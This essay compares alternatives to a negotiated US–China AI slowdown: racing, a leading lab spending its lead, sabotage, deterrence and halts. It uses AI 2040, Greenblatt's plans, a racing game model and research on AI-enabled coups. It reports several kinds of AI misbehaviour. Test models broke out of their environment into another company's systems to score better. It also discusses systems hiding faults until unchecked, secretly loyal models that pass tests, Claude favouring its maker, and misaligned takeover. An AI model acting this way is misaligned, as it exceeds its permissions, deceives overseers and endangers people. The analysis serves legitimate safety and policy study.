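# Racing, Self-Restraint, Sabotage or Shutdown: The Alternatives to a Negotiated AI Slowdown and Their Risks

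## The options and the dangers they are meant to reduce

Frontier AI development means building AI systems more capable than any that exist. A few companies, most of them in the United States, lead it, and Chinese developers trail them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks (Barnett and Scher, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). Superintelligence would go further, far exceeding the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect it within years and fear what it would do, and they have begun to set out what governments and companies could do before it arrives.

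One proposal is a negotiated slowdown, in which countries, mainly the United States and China, would agree to develop frontier AI more slowly and check each other's compliance. The fullest version of this proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit.

If no slowdown is negotiated, other options remain. Racing means developing frontier AI at close to full speed, with only a small share of resources spent on safety. A developer that is ahead can instead spend its lead (the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability) by slowing down for safety work for no longer than the lead allows. A state can lengthen its own lead by sabotaging a rival's AI programme, covertly or openly. States can also deter each other with the threat of sabotage, so that each holds back because others would disable a project that threatened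 to dominate them. Or the world can impose an indefinite halt, which stops frontier development everywhere with no date set for resuming it.

### Why a choice might be necessary

AI companies already use AI systems for part of their research, especially writing code. People still direct and correct the work, and the concern is what happens once they no longer need to. If an AI system could do the whole job, a company could run a very large number of AI researchers at once. They would build a better system sooner than people could, and that system would build the next one sooner still. This could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing progress, known as an intelligence explosion. Writers on the subject call its critical period takeoff, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI capable of taking control from humans.

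In the branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario where nobody slows down, AI software research runs at 5 times today's speed in early 2030 and at 10,000 times today's speed a year later, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary written for business readers. These figures are part of a scenario and aren't measurements, but they show why the team wants a decision before research speeds up that much. A government that waited for proof would have only months to act. It would also face a political trap. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, whenever a state considers slowing down alone, its analysts answer that its rival will carry on and overtake it.

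Whether AI research is close to automation is disputed, and the evidence on both sides is thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, argued that it is close in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. He starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The length of the coding tasks that AI agents can complete alone, measured by the time a person would need, has grown exponentially for years. Growth may have sped up recently, but this is hard to tell because METR's test has become too easy for the newest systems. He also extrapolates OpenAI's revenue, which has roughly tripled each year and at that pace would reach in the early 2030s the level he associates with AI able to do most jobs. This is weaker evidence, since revenue reflects what customers buy,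 not whether a system can conduct research. AI systems also still need many more examples than people do to learn a new task. Kokotajlo grants that this is the best remaining objection, but replies that AI research produces its own data in bulk, because one can check whether a change made the next model better. Forecasts also differ. Kokotajlo gives even odds on the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, while the scenario he helped to write places it in 2030. When his team finished its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025, the other authors' median dates for human-level general AI ranged from 2031 to 2035, and by the team's own estimate events have since moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed that scenario predicted. Barnett and Scher say only "the 2020s or 2030s" for AI smarter than the smartest humans. All of these forecasters take superintelligence seriously, but other researchers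 place it much later, and critics who regard AI as a normal technology doubt the premise altogether.

There is still a case for preparing despite such wide disagreement, because the means of checking compliance with an agreement would take a year or two to develop. But the disagreement weakens the case for any course justified only by the claim that superintelligence is about to arrive.

### Four harms

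Loss of control means that AI systems with unintended goals gain power that humans cannot take back. It is also called misaligned takeover, after alignment, the work of getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour its developers intend. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, through training, and cannot reliably check afterwards what those goals are. A system clever enough to recognise its situation could hide a fault until it no longer needed to, so trial and error would miss the faults that matter most. Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and that human extinction would likely follow.

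Kokotajlo illustrates this with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to score better on the test. Hugging Face detected the attack, and its aim seems to have been narrow and short-lived. The incident is good evidence that present systems will go far outside their instructions to get a better score. Kokotajlo's further claim, that later systems would seek lasting power, is an inference from the longer and more ambitious tasks that developers will set them.

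Concentration of power means that a small group gains lasting, unchecked power by controlling advanced AI, which could happen even if the AI obeys perfectly. 80,000 Hours sets out three mechanisms from Kokotajlo. One to three companies could take over most paid work, and their wealth would buy them unprecedented influence. They could also shape opinion through the chatbots that voters use to follow the news, with a bias too slight for anyone to prove. In the longer run, robot armies under AI command would remove a check on tyranny, because rulers would no longer need soldiers and police to cooperate. As evidence for the chatbot mechanism, Kokotajlo cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude favoured Anthropic when users asked it to compare job offers. The effect was not large, and bias towards an employer does not show that chatbots could swing an election. Barnett and Scher use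 a broader category, lock-in, which covers any lasting harmful arrangement of values or institutions, including a stable world dictatorship.

Great powers could go to war before anyone has built a superintelligence. If one country seems about to gain an overwhelming military and economic advantage from one, its rivals have reason to act while they still can. Kokotajlo imagines a Russian president who begins to suspect that American AI will soon find a counter to his nuclear weapons, and whose position would weaken with each month he waited.

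The remaining harm is misuse by small groups, such as terrorists, criminals and minor rogue states. Kokotajlo worries about it least, because defenders will usually have better AI and more money than attackers. He makes an exception for biological weapons, where a single release could do damage that no defence can undo. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic, and expect that, if nothing changes, developers will openly release highly capable models that anyone could use. Kokotajlo also lists mass unemployment, which he ranks above misuse. He fears that governments will care less about citizens who contribute nothing to the economy or the army.

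An option that reduces one of these harms can easily make another worse. Suppose the United States government merges its leading AI companies into one national project. One project is easier to guard than many, so terrorists are less likely to obtain its systems. But rival states now face a government that openly seeks control over AI worldwide, and whoever runs the project holds power that nobody else shares. Barnett and Scher compare such a project with a continuation of today's light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation and low under the project, while the risks of war and lock-in rise from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, but a reader could dispute any one of them and still accept that the trade-off exists.

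### The negotiated slowdown as a standard of comparison

Thomas Larsen started *AI 2040* and had the final say on its content. He wrote it with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Their earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The AI Futures Project stresses that the new scenario, told year by year from 2027, is a recommendation.

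In the story, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both sides pause all new training while existing models keep running. Research resumes in 2030 on four principles. First, developers slow down whenever safety requires it. Second, they publish nearly everything about their research. The exception, Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Third, companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Fourth, progress stays reversible. AI capability reaches the level of top human experts by 2035 and pauses there for alignment research, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 or later instead of around 2030.

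The checking depends on tracking compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the processing they provide. Few factories make the chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Owners and suppliers declare their holdings, each side inspects the other's sites, and monitoring devices confirm that no forbidden training takes place. Within a year, each government is confident that the other hides no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. *Introducing Plan A* gives a slightly different figure, with 98.5 percent of existing chips located. The missing chips could supply a covert project, meaning an AI programme hidden from the parties to an agreement.

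Data centres built under the deal are also a danger, because if the deal failed after some years, racing could resume with ten or even a hundred times the compute. Computing power that accumulates during a pause and speeds up progress if the pause ends is called a compute overhang. The proposal is therefore that both sides would lose whatever they built after signing. China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them, and each owner would destroy its machines rather than let the rival take them. Alternatively, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres.

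Views from outside the team support parts of this design. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, but expects technical and political barriers for some activities, and severe political ones for detailed rules on mobile AI-enabled devices in fields such as weaponry. A deal about fixed data centres avoids much of that difficulty, but it would not settle what armies do with the AI they already have. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal, arguing that it covers compute visibility and mutual destruction at length but contains no decision procedures. That omission is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how capable the next systems are allowed to be. It is also uncertain how long any such agreement would last.

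### Three ways of sorting the options

The alternatives have acquired several sets of names, because the people who classified them were asking different questions.

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, described four trajectories for how states might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them, for decades if necessary. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. Light-Touch continues the present arrangement of private companies under little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, development stays slow because countries threaten to interfere with one another's projects. Barnett and Scher favour a halt and call the risks of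 the other three unacceptable. They think one trajectory could lead to another. Light-Touch seems unstable to them, since governments will want more control as AI gains military and economic weight, and a national project could still change course towards a halt.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, published in October 2025, Greenblatt ordered his plans by political will and asked how much time for safety work each level of will would provide. He considered only loss of control. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and yields about ten years. In Plan B, the United States government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months and then hands the work over to AI systems somewhat hastily. In Plan D, most of the company is indifferent, and a small internal team does what it can with limited compute. In Plan E, there is almost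 no dedicated effort, and the sensible task is to create the missing will. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which gives company staff and managers a large part in the outcome.

Greenblatt then co-wrote *AI 2040*, which gives similar letters different meanings. The scenario branches in 2029, and each plan describes what the United States does next. Plan A is the negotiated slowdown. Under Plan B, the country sabotages China's programme and uses the longer lead to work on safety. Plan C uses the existing lead for the same purpose, Plan D races, and Plan S, for "shut it all down", halts frontier progress for at least a few years. A supplement by Lifland, which Hamamoto summarises, defines the plans more precisely. Racing counts as Plan D if developers devote at least 1 percent of resources to safety, and as Plan E if they devote less. Plan C is a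 slowdown of a month or more that a leading laboratory undertakes without domestic regulation. Plan C+ is a slowdown of at least two months produced by domestic regulation, without sabotage of China. Kokotajlo used a looser definition of Plan C when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, and included modest regulation in it. He also explained that Plans B, C and D can be either first choices or fallbacks. In the scenario they are fallbacks, adopted after negotiations fail because Washington refuses to let China verify American compliance.

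The two sets of letters differ most clearly at B. If the American government obtained two years for safety work by regulating its own companies and tightening export controls, Greenblatt would call that Plan B because of the time gained and the political will behind it. *AI 2040* would classify it as C+ because it involved no sabotage. If the same two years came from attacks on Chinese data centres, it would be Plan B on both lists. The three classifications correspond roughly as follows when sorted by what the actors do.

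| Course of action | Barnett and Scher | Greenblatt | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated slowdown | No exact counterpart; an Off Switch would supply the machinery | Plan A | Plan A |
| Sabotage | No separate trajectory; may occur under Threat of Sabotage | Plan B, if sabotage is how the government gains time | Plan B |
| Spending the lead | No separate trajectory | Plan C; Plan B if the government secures a year or more | Plans C and C+ |
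| Racing | Light-Touch, or US National Project if the state runs it | Plan D; Plan E with almost no safety effort | Plan D; Plan E below 1 percent for safety |
| Threat of sabotage | Threat of Sabotage | No counterpart | No separate plan |
| Indefinite halt | Off Switch and Halt | No separate plan | Plan S |

The threat of sabotage has its own row only because Barnett and Scher classify states of the world. A government can adopt or propose the other courses, but it cannot simply adopt this one. The threat exists when several countries can observe and disable one another's projects, and each believes the others would disable theirs. *AI 2040* uses the same logic of deterrence, but within Plan A, to protect an agreement that both sides have already signed.

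## Racing to build superintelligence first

Racing requires no treaty and no new law, so it happens if governments decide nothing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the D in Plan D stands for "do nothing" or "default". Some people also defend racing as the right choice, though they do not all mean the same race.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. In a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail", he argued that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, because AI would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. He thought China could still catch up by stealing American research and by building power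 plants and data centres faster. He had little faith in a treaty, because either side could break out of it and a short sprint might be enough to win.

He thought a close race was the most dangerous situation, and he wanted the United States far enough ahead that it could give up some of its lead to slow down for safety at the critical point. Under Plan D, by contrast, developers never slow down. He also expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

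In 2025 the government instead left the work to companies, although it adopted the language of a race. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, promised that "winning the AI race will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing". According to Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’*, the plan mostly consolidated executive orders issued since January. The law firm Goodwin (2025) counted one use of the word "safety" in the plan. *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation* quotes the argument for speed, which is that the country with the biggest AI industry will set the standards that others follow and gain "broad economic and military benefits".

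Later statements took the same position. In December 2025, an executive order called for legislation that would leave AI companies "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", the Cato Institute reports. The White House then proposed a national framework for AI law, warning that conflicting state laws would weaken "our ability to lead in the global AI race". According to ESG Dive, it also urged Congress not to create a new federal rule-making body for AI.

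Aschenbrenner and the White House both describe a race, but they mean different things by it. In Aschenbrenner's race, whoever builds superintelligence first can dictate terms to everyone else. The Action Plan describes a contest for markets, standards and military strength, in which a country can be ahead this year and behind the next. Someone can accept the Action Plan's argument without believing that superintelligence is near. But such a person has no reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe to gain a few months, because a short lead decides much less in this contest than in Aschenbrenner's.

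Developers have their own reasons. Anthropic has long presented itself as a bet that powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one company does, and that careful developers should therefore be at the frontier. On this view, a company that dropped out would lose influence over the industry while less careful competitors carried on. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic added that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, which would make them hard to study without building such systems. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that society adapts better to gradually improving systems than to one sudden jump.

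The argument about learning has some merit. Nobody could have studied the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 before agents capable of it existed. But a developer learns from such an incident only if it has time to investigate before training the next system, and racing shortens that time. The argument therefore supports building capable systems and then stopping to examine them more than it supports Plan D.

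Another weakness of the argument about careless competitors is that every competitor can make it. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the dangers but go ahead because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. This is speculation about motives, but if it is right, most of them must be wrong about being the best choice, and the race continues regardless of who is right. The argument also doesn't commit a company to racing forever, because a company can want to stay at the frontier and still want the whole frontier to move more slowly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Hamamoto lists among the developments since *AI 2040* appeared.

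The claim that a country loses its lead by slowing down also assumes that followers make progress by themselves. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Chinese developers can benefit from American work through leaked algorithms and through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They would gain less from both if American models improved more slowly. This weakens the case for racing but does not remove it, because a follower could still use what it had already learned, and it would no longer depend on the leader once it caught up.

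### Private companies and a national project

The Action Plan supports a race between companies rather than one run by the state. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the plan's longest part as a programme of deregulation, research investment and faster adoption, in which the Office of Management and Budget leads a search for rules to revise or repeal. American companies then race each other as well as China. The AI Futures Project called these twin arms races in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading company's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind it.

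In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level general AI. If such a project merged the leading American companies, it would end the race between them. If the leading company's closest competitor had also been American, the project would have a longer lead over its closest remaining rival than any company had before. Whether this made the work safer would depend on how the project used the extra time. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might be unwilling to slow down.

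### Plan D step by step

*AI 2040* describes what a private race might look like. According to Hamamoto's summary, the American president promises "light-touch AI regulation to prioritize AI innovation". The large laboratories automate their own research, race each other through the intelligence explosion, and call this responsible scaling. They publish long documents about their models and brief the executive branch and outside auditors, but outsiders learn little else. The policy towards China is to reach superintelligence first. Kokotajlo adds that companies and the government would put AI in charge of military tasks, weapons development and robot factories, fearing that China was doing the same.

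For each stage, the scenario gives a date and the speed of AI software research relative to today's. The last column shows how long a year of progress at today's speed would take at that stage.

| Date in the scenario | Stage | Speed of software research | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | AI that fully automates coding | 5 times | About 10 weeks |
| Mid 2030 | AI researcher better than human researchers | 25 times | About two weeks |
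| Late 2030 | AI that outperforms top experts in every field | 250 times | About a day and a half |
| Late 2030 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 2,000 times | About 4 hours |
| Early 2031 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times | Under an hour |

Automated coding removes only part of the work, since people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Once AI does that too, the speed of research rises tenfold or more between the middle and the end of 2030. The figures depend on how much research can speed up while the supply of chips grows far more slowly. If progress needs many large experiments, researchers will have to wait for computers however quickly they think, and the later stages will take longer than the table shows.

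The scenario refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for what happens next. In that ending, the leading company finds signs that its newest system is misaligned but carries on because a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. AI systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone.

The team calls Plan D "atrocious" for three reasons. First, the team expects developers to lose control of their systems, because an intelligence explosion at nearly full speed leaves people no time to understand what the systems are doing. The supplement to the scenario allows Plan D about 200 years of safety researchers' work, compared with a million years under Plan A. Second, even safely aligned systems would be aligned to somebody, and a company head or president would face a strong temptation to become a dictator. Third, countries that saw an American intelligence explosion coming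 might start a war to prevent it.

The objection about control is the most contested, even among the six authors. One puts the chance of losing control in these circumstances at around 40 percent, much lower than some of the others do. AI researchers working at 250 times today's speed could also do safety research, as a defender of racing might point out. But Plan D doesn't require developers to devote more than 1 percent of their resources to safety, and they would have to trust research done by the systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

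Opponents of racing wrote this story and chose its assumptions. Larsen (2026) complains in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through rival plans, including Aschenbrenner's and the Action Plan, in nearly as much depth as his team's own, so this story remains the most detailed account of racing. Advocates of racing could have written their own scenario showing year by year how a race ends well, but they have not yet done so.

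### Why competitors cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) to show that a race can reduce safety even if no one is careless.

In the model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the winning team gets 1 and the losing team gets 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity, and it measures how much each team minds the other winning. When e is 0, neither team cares who wins, and when e is 1, a team finds the other's success as bad as a disaster.

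Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the follower must accept a safety level below s − D, and would then win with an expected result of just under s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and this success is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower expects s(1 − e). It therefore gains by overtaking only if

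s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can raise its safety level, s, as far as D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It has no reason to choose less, because its expected result equals s. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses min(1, D/e).

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. It would expect almost 0.3 from doing so and only 0.25 from staying behind, so it would overtake, and the chance of disaster would rise to just over 70 percent. The leader would have made the outcome more dangerous by trying to be more careful. In equilibrium the follower sets its own safety at 0.2, which leaves it level with the leader and ready to win if the leader slows down any further. (The model needs a rule for ties,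 and the leader wins them.)

The table shows the chance of disaster for other values.

| Leader's advantage D | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

In the model, doubling the lead has the same effect on safety as halving the enmity. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's case, because a longer lead allows more caution. But if leaders justify the effort by describing the rival's victory as a catastrophe, they increase the enmity, and the same lead then adds less safety.

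The derivation agrees with the equilibrium that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give for publicly known capabilities. They also let capabilities vary at random. If two teams' capabilities are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 42 percent at e = 0.5 and 67 percent at e = 1. Adding teams tends to make matters worse under these conditions because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

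The paper finds, surprisingly, that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the same calculation gives a 50 percent chance of disaster at e = 1 and none at e = 0.5. A team that does not know whether it is ahead gains less by cutting safety, since the cut may be unnecessary or may not be enough. This result counts against proposals for complete openness about AI research, but the model has no inspectors or agreements. In a negotiated slowdown, openness is useful mainly because it lets the parties enforce the deal.

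Several other simplifications affect the conclusions one can draw from the model. The teams choose once, so neither can watch the other, make an offer or build trust. Both know exactly how dangerous a given level of safety is, whereas a real follower might underestimate the danger and overtake the leader when the model predicts it would hold back. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. But some safety work, such as making systems follow instructions, makes a product more useful to customers, so a developer loses nothing by doing it. Finally, a follower may gain little by cutting safety. If a Chinese laboratory spends 2 percent of its resources on safety and is held back mainly by a shortage of chips, abandoning safety work will hardly speed it up. The model applies better to precautions that cause long delays, such as months of testing before a system is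 put to use.

The model can't be used to estimate the real probability of disaster, because no one can measure D or e for the United States and China. It does show how two developers who both prefer safety can end up with little of it. It can also be used to compare domestic and international races. Suppose the leading American company is 0.05 ahead of another American company and 0.2 ahead of China, and e is 0.5 in both races. The domestic competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.1. Merging the two American companies into a national project would raise the limit to 0.4. If the merger alarmed China and raised e to 1 on both sides, the limit would fall to 0.2, and most of the gain would be lost.

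### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the racers' main assumptions but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. These are the beliefs that would persuade the American government to start a national project.

The same beliefs make such a project dangerous in three ways. A rival that understood what it was about to lose would have reason to attack before the project succeeded. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they failed to align it, and haste makes that failure more likely. Whoever controlled such an AI could use it against courts, legislatures and voters as easily as against foreign armies. So even the winner might lose the security and democracy it had raced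 to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States would do better to cooperate with other states to prevent the development of superintelligence.

They also dispute the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, racing alone 0.8, a race between both 0.4, and holding back while the other races 0.2. A state that is certain of the other's restraint should hold back too, since 1 is more than 0.8. A state that is unsure should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth 1.2 instead, racing would be the better choice even for a state that was certain of the other's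 restraint. Reliable verification could therefore be enough to end the race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement would also need penalties.

The argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, which is open to doubt. To disarm a nuclear power, a state would have to find its submarines and mobile missiles, or stop them from firing, within a lead that might last only months. A superintelligence might manage that, but nobody can show that it would. If the advantage is large but not decisive, a rival has less reason to start a war over it, and racing may still be worthwhile. The argument therefore applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner than to the Action Plan, which could be defended as a pursuit of larger markets and better weapons, on the grounds that no sensible rival would go to war over those. But that defense requires giving up the claim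 that coming second would be fatal.

It is also doubtful that governments would be rational and fully aware in practice. They may not realise how close a project is to superintelligence, or may not believe its claims. An unaware rival would not attack, but it would not be racing to build superintelligence either, so there would be much less reason to hurry, unless its companies were racing for profit while the state paid no attention. The most dangerous case may be partial awareness, in which a government notices late and underestimates how much time it has left.

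The inference about control is weaker than the one about power. An AI that could overpower its makers would not necessarily do so. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy can accept every premise about military advantage and still think the race is worth running. On that view, Katzke and Futerman's conclusion rests on the dangers of war and dictatorship, and the numbers in the example above might change enough to restore the prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about the difficulty of alignment therefore also disagree about what sort of agreement could work.

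### Power in the hands of the winner

A race could still lead to dictatorship even if alignment succeeds completely. The AI Futures Project expects a race to leave a tiny group, or one person, in control of the world's only superintelligences for some months. The systems would present their owners with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the nonprofit Forethought, examines how this might happen inside a democracy. A plotter with AI would need fewer helpers who might refuse, resign or warn others. The report describes three conditions that make this dangerous.

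AI workers may be loyal to the head of an institution rather than to its rules. A general with human staff officers needs many of them to cooperate to carry out an unlawful order. If AI systems do the officers' work and the developer has trained them to obey the general, the general doesn't need any officer's cooperation. No one has to tamper with the systems, because they are doing what their designers intended.

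Another condition is secret loyalty. A developer, or a few of its employees, could train a system to serve them while behaving normally in every test. Since AI systems would by then be doing much of the research, that system could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Governments and armies would adopt these successors because they were the best available, and the loyalty might stay hidden until it was needed. Current methods for examining a model cannot reliably rule this out.

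The third is exclusive access. A small group might have AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning and persuasion. Racing makes this more likely because of the speed of research. In the scenario's Plan D, software research reaches 250 times today's speed in late 2030. At that speed, a three-month lead equals about 60 years of progress at today's rate. A company with an ordinary commercial lead could briefly become more powerful than every other institution, including the government meant to supervise it. If the company kept its best systems for internal use, outsiders might not know this had happened.

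These conditions could allow someone to seize power in several ways. A head of state might use AI-controlled forces in a military coup. A company might build its own armed robots or drones once AI had made manufacturing fast enough. Or an elected leader might dismantle democracy gradually, using AI to replace unwilling officials, watch opponents and steer public debate. Mass unemployment would help a ruler in any of these cases. As ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* explains in its account of *AI 2040*, people without work would come to depend on a few rulers.

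A national project removes most of the checks on power that exist in a race among private companies. In a private race, no single person commands all the best systems at the start, companies can examine their competitors' products for hidden loyalties, and the government keeps an army that no company controls. In a national project, the best AI, the army and the intelligence services answer to the same president, and secrecy rules keep legislators and outside researchers from seeing the work. But a government has inspectors general, courts and legislative committees that a company lacks, and they could supervise the project if the law gave them access early enough. A private race also loses its advantage if one company pulls far ahead, and the Plan D timeline implies that one would.

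Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several defences. Developers could train systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They could also let outside experts audit models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. Governments could write such rules into their contracts for military AI. None of these measures requires a slowdown, so a careful racer could adopt them. But each takes time and exposes secrets, so developers who fear losing have reason to postpone them.

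The evidence for this danger is indirect because no one has yet carried out a coup with AI. The report's argument rests on past coups and expected capabilities, and it can understate the obstacles a plotter would face. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, factories take time to build, and other countries would react. If armed forces remained mostly human until years after superintelligence arrived, a military coup would still need soldiers. This safeguard would be weaker if a race with China led governments to automate their forces quickly, as Kokotajlo expects under Plan D.

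### If the alternative is an authoritarian winner

People who favour racing can accept much of this and still argue that an authoritarian winner would be worse. A dictatorship armed with superintelligence might never end. The Chinese Communist Party already rules without competitive elections or independent courts, so it would have fewer checks to remove. An American winner might not abuse its power, and even a poor chance of keeping democracy is better than none. The AI Futures Project agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally correct, but it declines to advocate a strategy with so high a chance of extinction or global dictatorship and prefers to argue for something better.

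In the racing model, the reply can succeed, but only if e is high. Suppose the United States could win a race with a safety level of 0.4, or stand aside and let China develop superintelligence so carefully that disaster was impossible. Racing gives the United States an expected result of 0.4, and standing aside gives it 1 − e. If a Chinese victory is half as good as an American one, e is 0.5 and standing aside is better. If it is only a fifth as good, e is 0.8 and racing is better, despite a 60 percent chance of disaster. The assumption that China would be perfectly careful is generous, and if China were hasty too, racing would look better than it does here.

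The danger of a coup at home lowers e. In the calculation, an American victory without a disaster is worth 1. If such a victory has a one in four chance of ending in an American dictatorship as bad as the Chinese one, its value at e = 0.8 falls to 0.8. Racing with a safety level of 0.4 is then worth 0.32 and standing aside is worth 0.2, so the advantage of racing falls from 0.2 to 0.12. The advantage disappears if the chance of dictatorship is five in eight. An American who wants to race to keep the world free therefore has a strong reason to support checks on whoever would control the American systems, including the president.

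A high e also reduces safety, which this comparison leaves out. If each side regards the other's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, each will give up nearly all its safety to prevent it, and the 0.4 in the example becomes unattainable. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 on both sides, the leader can keep its safety at only 0.25. Racing then gives the United States 0.25 before allowing for a coup, against 0.2 for standing aside. The one in four chance of an American dictatorship lowers the value of racing to 0.2, the same as standing aside. Either country could expect far more if neither had to fear that the other would build superintelligence first.

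## A leading laboratory uses its lead to slow down

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States far enough ahead to give up part of its lead when safety required it. Plan C applies the same idea to a single company. The leading company develops AI at full speed until its systems reach a dangerous threshold, usually the ability to automate AI research. It then stops or slows work on making them more capable and puts its staff, chips and AI systems to work on safety. When a rival is about to overtake it, the company speeds up again, using whatever it has learned.

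### Who slows down

Under Plan C, no law requires other companies to wait, so the leading laboratory can slow down only until its closest competitor, probably another American company, catches up. Under Plan C+, regulation slows every American company, so the slowdown can last until China catches up. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates of how long takeoff would last: about a year under Plan D, 1.1 years under Plan C and 1.5 years under Plan C+. Compared with Plan D, a laboratory acting alone would gain about five weeks, and regulation would gain about six months.

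*AI 2040* includes a short story about Plan C. A president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that would let countries like them run their own frontier projects. The talks fail. The leading American laboratory, close to automating its research, reluctantly pauses, but its competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies then tell the president that they could devote 20 percent of their compute to safety and still outpace China, and they resume using AI systems to improve AI. For the rest of the story, *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which people keep control of AI but very few of them hold power. The team considers Plan C better than racing but still a bad plan, because the safety staff would be too few,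 too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

A laboratory could also leave the frontier for good. Scott Alexander opposes this position, which he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the dispute in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Supporters hold that a company that understands the danger must stop even if its competitors continue, and that employees who understand it must resign even if they work on safety. Alexander wants a global pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks, much of humanity's chance of survival depends on how well the companies handle alignment, and they will handle it better with worried people inside them. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm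 clearly do have an effect.

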